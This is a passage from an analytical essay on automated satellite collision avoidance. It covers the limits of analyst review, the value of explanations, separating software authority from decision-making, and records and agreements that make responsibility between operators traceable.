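The time analysts have for each case differs widely between operators. At ESA, about two alerts per satellite per week need an analyst's attention, so a team responsible for 15 satellites would get one every 5.6 hours on average. Starlink's satellites make about 47 maneuvers an hour. Ten analysts on duty around the clock would have less than 13 minutes for each maneuver, with no breaks. One analyst working alone would have time to read the Pc but hardly to check whether the covariance behind it is realistic. Matthias dismisses expert review for a related reason: people build many of these machines because too few experts are available.

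Approval also tends to cover only decisions to maneuver, so an analyst can stop a needless maneuver but never sees the events the model dismissed. To catch missed collisions, the analyst would have to review the no-go decisions. In the earlier calculation for 10,000 events at the usual threshold, DLR's network would choose no-go for about 8,230, and an average of 0.07 of those would end in a collision, or about one in 118,000. At ten minutes per review, an analyst would need about eleven years of full-time work, on average, to come across one.

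The analyst might not recognize it either. Suppose the review reverses half of the dangerous no-go decisions and 10% of the harmless ones. For every 10,000 events, it would then add about 823 maneuvers and avert 0.035 collisions, or one collision per 23,500 extra maneuvers. At the usual threshold, which treats one collision as being as bad as 10,000 maneuvers, the review would do more harm than good. It would be worthwhile only if the operator had a much lower tolerance for risk, or if analysts were much better at telling dangerous decisions from harmless ones.

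There is little direct evidence on how satellite analysts respond to a model's advice. The usual worry is that they will approve whatever it recommends. An analyst who does this will almost never see a collision result, and so is unlikely to learn from experience that the habit is dangerous. But people also ignore useful advice. *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025) reports a ship-tracking experiment in which participants first had to gather plenty of evidence and use a machine-learning aid. Once they could choose, they gathered less evidence and used the aid less often, though they still did better than in trials without it. These findings may not carry over to satellites, where a decision can take days and analysts rarely learn whether they were right.

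Air traffic control offers closer evidence because controllers also keep moving objects apart, though they see far more of the results. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) describes MAHALO, a European project that varied how closely a program's advice matched the controllers' own approach and how much of its working it showed. The match affected how controllers responded, but showing more of the working made no clear difference. If satellite analysts behave similarly, their approval will be least useful when they and the model are making the same mistake.

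A satellite operator can test whether its analysts check the model's decisions before approving them. It can have analysts record their own decision before they see the model's, and it can include simulated alerts with known faults. If analysts approve nearly all of the faulty alerts, the operator should treat the model as acting alone and test it accordingly, even if the analysts are formally assigned to supervise it.

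### Whether an explanation exposes an error

NASA's CARA team wants models whose predictions can be explained. Mashiku and colleagues object that a neural network gives little insight into the physical reasons for its predictions. They argue that operators need those reasons to check a recommendation against their own procedures, and that accountability is essential in operational decisions. An analyst who can report only that the model's output was "no-go" gives the owner of the other satellite little explanation.

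An explanation could help the analyst catch a mistake, depending on where the mistake is. For example, a model might rate an approach as low-risk mainly because the catalog lists the other object as a payload, which was one of the winning rules in ESA's competition. An analyst who sees that reason and knows that the satellite stopped working years ago can reject the recommendation immediately.

Suppose the model reports that the fragment will pass 300 m above the satellite, with an uncertainty of 30 m. That is a clear miss, by ten standard deviations. If the covariance is wrong and the real uncertainty is 300 m, the miss is only one standard deviation. The explanation would describe the model's reasoning accurately but repeat the faulty number, so it would not reveal the error. It could even make matters worse by giving the analyst a sensible physical account to believe.

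For this kind of error, a warning about the data is more useful than an explanation of the decision, because an analyst can act on the warning, for example by requesting another radar pass. Mashiku and colleagues trained a small network to flag events whose miss distance was hard to predict, and it was right 85.8% of the time. Predictions tended to be unreliable for events with few tracking observations.

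Air traffic controllers seem to want explanations of a system's advice more for documenting a decision than for making it. Fennedy and colleagues took eight licensed controllers through an imaginary conflict between aircraft and asked when they would need an explanation. All eight wanted one for writing reports, and seven wanted one for justifying a decision to a supervisor. They were less likely to want one when the advice matched their own assessment. In earlier trials that the paper reviews, controllers preferred a display with no explanation to more elaborate ones. The study was very small and the scenario hypothetical, but the findings give some reason to doubt that explanations will catch mistakes that the controller and the system share.

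The account also has to be true. *Decisions without deciders*, an August 2026 essay on military space systems in The Space Review, warns that a second model asked to explain the first one afterwards will produce a plausible story instead of the real reasons. A direct test of whether explanations help satellite analysts catch errors would give two groups the same alerts, some with planted errors, and show explanations to only one group. NASA's review reports no such test, so its case for explanations as a safeguard is still mostly an argument from principle. There is a stronger case for using explanations to help account for decisions to others.

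### Oktenli's case for separate authority

In *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver* (September 14, 2026), Oktenli asks what software may do and who allowed it. He divides collision avoidance into three layers. The evidence layer covers where the objects may be and how uncertain that is. The decision layer compares the options, including their timing and cost. The authority layer determines which maneuvers the software may start, under what conditions, and who can veto them.

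A program that calculates a Pc, compares it with a threshold and moves the satellite merges all three. Two encounters with the same Pc may call for different actions, for example if one involves old data or another satellite that can also move. Oktenli says that such a program still contains judgment, in code and purchasing decisions made months or years before. The table above shows the same shift of responsibility. Keeping authority separate would at least force someone to write down and sign what the software may do.

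He says that requiring a person to approve every small correction could itself be dangerous at the scale of today's fleets. Operators could instead authorize small, reversible adjustments in advance. Large maneuvers, or encounters in which the other side's intentions are unclear, would need stronger evidence, coordination or a new decision by a person. His central principle is that the software should have less authority when data get old, covariances deteriorate, models give conflicting results or communication fails, and should not gain authority merely because time is running out.

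Bad data and short deadlines often arrive together. Mashiku and colleagues describe a satellite that made a routine maneuver and then had a minor conjunction, which went away by the fifth day. Solar activity then produced a high-risk conjunction with only several hours' notice. A storm like that degrades predictions for a whole fleet at once. If Starlink's software sent even a tenth of its maneuvers to people for approval, they would receive nearly five requests an hour, and probably more during the storm. Many requests would not be answered in time, so the satellites waiting for permission would stay on course.

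Staying on course can be more dangerous than maneuvering. For example, a satellite might lose contact with its operator a few hours before an encounter with a collision probability of 3 in 10,000. Assume that a collision is as bad as 10,000 early maneuvers, that a late maneuver is as bad as two early ones, and that the new path, which has not been screened, adds a collision risk of 1 in 100,000. If the other object cannot maneuver, the expected harm equals 3 early maneuvers for staying and 2.1 for moving. If the other object is a working satellite, there is an even chance that it will also move, and two simultaneous maneuvers cancel each other out.

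| Other object | Expected loss from staying | Expected loss from moving |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket fragment | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| Working satellite that may also move | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Taking away the software's authority to move would increase the expected loss with the fragment but reduce it with the working satellite. Oktenli's principle allows for this, because he says the software may still carry out the safest response that someone has already authorized for poor data. But the principle does not determine what that response is, so somebody has to work it out beforehand for each kind of failure. That person then has much of the responsibility that the analyst used to have. "Shrink" should mean fewer permitted maneuvers, and should not automatically mean waiting for a person.

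### When two satellites can both move

Better judgment by one operator cannot solve the problem in the second row of the table. If two operators each tossed a coin to decide whether to move, half the time they would both move or both wait. Two copies of the same program could do worse, since they might choose the same maneuver for the same reason.

In the best-known case, staff at the two operators communicated by email. ESA's wind-measuring satellite Aeolus was due to pass close to a SpaceX satellite, Starlink 44, at 11:02 UTC on September 2, 2019. According to ESA (2019), its staff contacted SpaceX on August 28, and within a day SpaceX replied that it had no plan to act. The collision probability passed ESA's threshold of 1 in 10,000 the next evening and had reached about 1 in 1,000 by Sunday, September 1, when ESA ordered a maneuver. Aeolus fired its thrusters half an orbit before the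 encounter, to pass 350 m higher.

SpaceX's statement, quoted in *ESA Urges Automated Satellite Collision Avoidance Systems After Aeolus/Starlink Maneuver*, is consistent with most of this. According to SpaceX, the collision probability was about 1 in 50,000 when the two teams last exchanged emails, and both thought at the time that a maneuver was unnecessary. The estimate then rose to 1.69 in 1,000, but a bug in SpaceX's paging system kept its on-call operator from seeing ESA's later messages.

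Holger Krag of ESA said that "no one was at fault here", which is reasonable as a statement about blame. But SpaceX still had a duty to keep its pager working, and it owed the explanation it gave. Its early refusal to move Starlink 44 turned out to be useful because ESA could expect the satellite to stay on its predicted path. If SpaceX's operator had seen the later messages and raised Starlink 44 by the same 350 m without telling ESA, the two maneuvers would have roughly cancelled out.

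In a note to the UN dated December 3, 2021, China reported that its crewed space station had moved twice that year to avoid Starlink satellites (Permanent Mission of China to the United Nations, *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities*, 2021). The first satellite had come down from about 555 km to 382 km, close to the station's altitude, before the encounter on July 1. The second was maneuvering continuously during the encounter on October 21. China said that it did not know that satellite's maneuver strategy and could not easily assess the errors in its predicted orbit. It also reminded other countries that states are responsible for their companies' activities in space.

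According to The Space Review, the astronomer Jonathan McDowell checked public orbit data and confirmed that both close passes occurred as China described. He estimated that without the station's maneuver, the October pass would have been within a kilometer. His findings support China's account of the geometry, but Pc cannot be calculated from distance alone. The United States responded with its own *Note verbale dated 28 January 2022* (Permanent Mission of the United States to the United Nations, 2022). Whatever the exact risk, China raised a real problem with satellites that plan their own maneuvers. Other operators cannot stay out of their way without knowing where they are about to go.

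In December 2025, Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice president, complained that one of nine satellites launched by a Chinese Kinetica 1 rocket had passed 200 m from Starlink 6079 without any coordination that SpaceX knew of. CAS Space, which operates the rocket, replied that it chooses launch times to avoid known objects, and that the approach came nearly 48 hours after the satellites separated, when its mission was over. *Spacecraft from Chinese launch nearly slammed into Starlink satellite, SpaceX says* (2025) includes both accounts.

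Jonathan's Space Report (2025), McDowell's newsletter, lists the launch at 04:03 UTC on December 10 and the encounter at about 03:30 on December 12, which fits CAS Space's timing. McDowell agrees that the two objects appear to have come dangerously close, though the 200 m figure comes from SpaceX. He thinks the other object may have been an Earth-observation satellite belonging to the United Arab Emirates. US tracking data did not arrive in time for SpaceX to maneuver.

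Starlink's software lacked the data to make a decision in this case, and no party was clearly responsible for preventing the collision. CAS Space had finished its launch screening, the trackers had not yet delivered usable data, and the new satellite's owner had apparently not shared its path. SpaceX says this gap after a launch can last from one day to several weeks.

When another operator doesn't respond, SpaceX's rule is to look for another way to reach them and, if that fails, to move its own satellite. In the six months to May 2026, its satellites maneuvered 1,809 times to avoid a single Chinese satellite. The rule works as long as the other satellite doesn't maneuver. If a second operator with self-maneuvering satellites adopted the same rule, both would maneuver whenever they failed to reach each other.

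### Records and agreements that make responsibility traceable

After a collision, people will ask different questions to establish different kinds of responsibility. They can answer only some of them from the messages and the model version, which a legal claim would need anyway. *Decisions without deciders*, the essay in The Space Review, also recommends recording the software's confidence, the options it scored and the authority behind each decision, and naming a person who can override the software. These suggestions apply to satellites too, with some additions for supervision and coordination.

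| Question | Record needed |
|---|---|
| Was the decision poor, or only the data? | The messages as received, their age, and the software's stated confidence |
| Was there a better option? | Every option considered, including staying on course, with its score |
| Could anyone have foreseen the mistake? | The model version, its training data and its test results |
| Who let the software decide? | Signed limits, with a name and an expiry date |
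| Did a person really review it? | The analyst's own judgment beforehand, the time spent and the reason given |
| Which satellite should have moved? | Time-stamped offers, acceptances and refusals |

The software must keep these records for no-go decisions too, or they will be missing for the events in which it failed to act. If nobody was careless, the records would not put anyone at fault, but they would make it harder for the supplier, the data team and the operations staff to blame one another.

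Agreements between operators have to settle who moves, until when, and what happens if nobody answers. The 2021 agreement between NASA and SpaceX settles who moves by assigning that job to SpaceX. Carnegie Endowment (2022) notes that the agreement runs for ten years, but that within about a year NASA seemed to consider such one-off arrangements insufficient. The number of agreements needed also grows quickly, since 50 operators would need 1,225 to cover every pair.

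A shared register would scale better. In an interview published by Kratos, a company that sells satellite technology, the interviewee proposes that every automated system register what it may decide, so that other operators can rely on it. An operator that claimed too little authority would be at a disadvantage in negotiations, while one that claimed too much would risk liability. Each entry should also include what the system does by default when contact fails. If one satellite defaults to moving and the other to staying, they can avoid each other without communicating. If both have the same default, the register needs a tie-breaking rule, and the operators can find that out before the satellites approach each other.

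Newly launched satellites need a separate rule, because they may not yet have a catalog number that others can look up. SpaceX arranges temporary numbers before launch and uploads its satellites' predicted paths as soon as it can, usually several hours after deployment. If something similar had been required for every launch, the military's eight-hour screening cycle could have produced a warning well before the December encounter, provided the new satellite's owner could determine its orbit in time.
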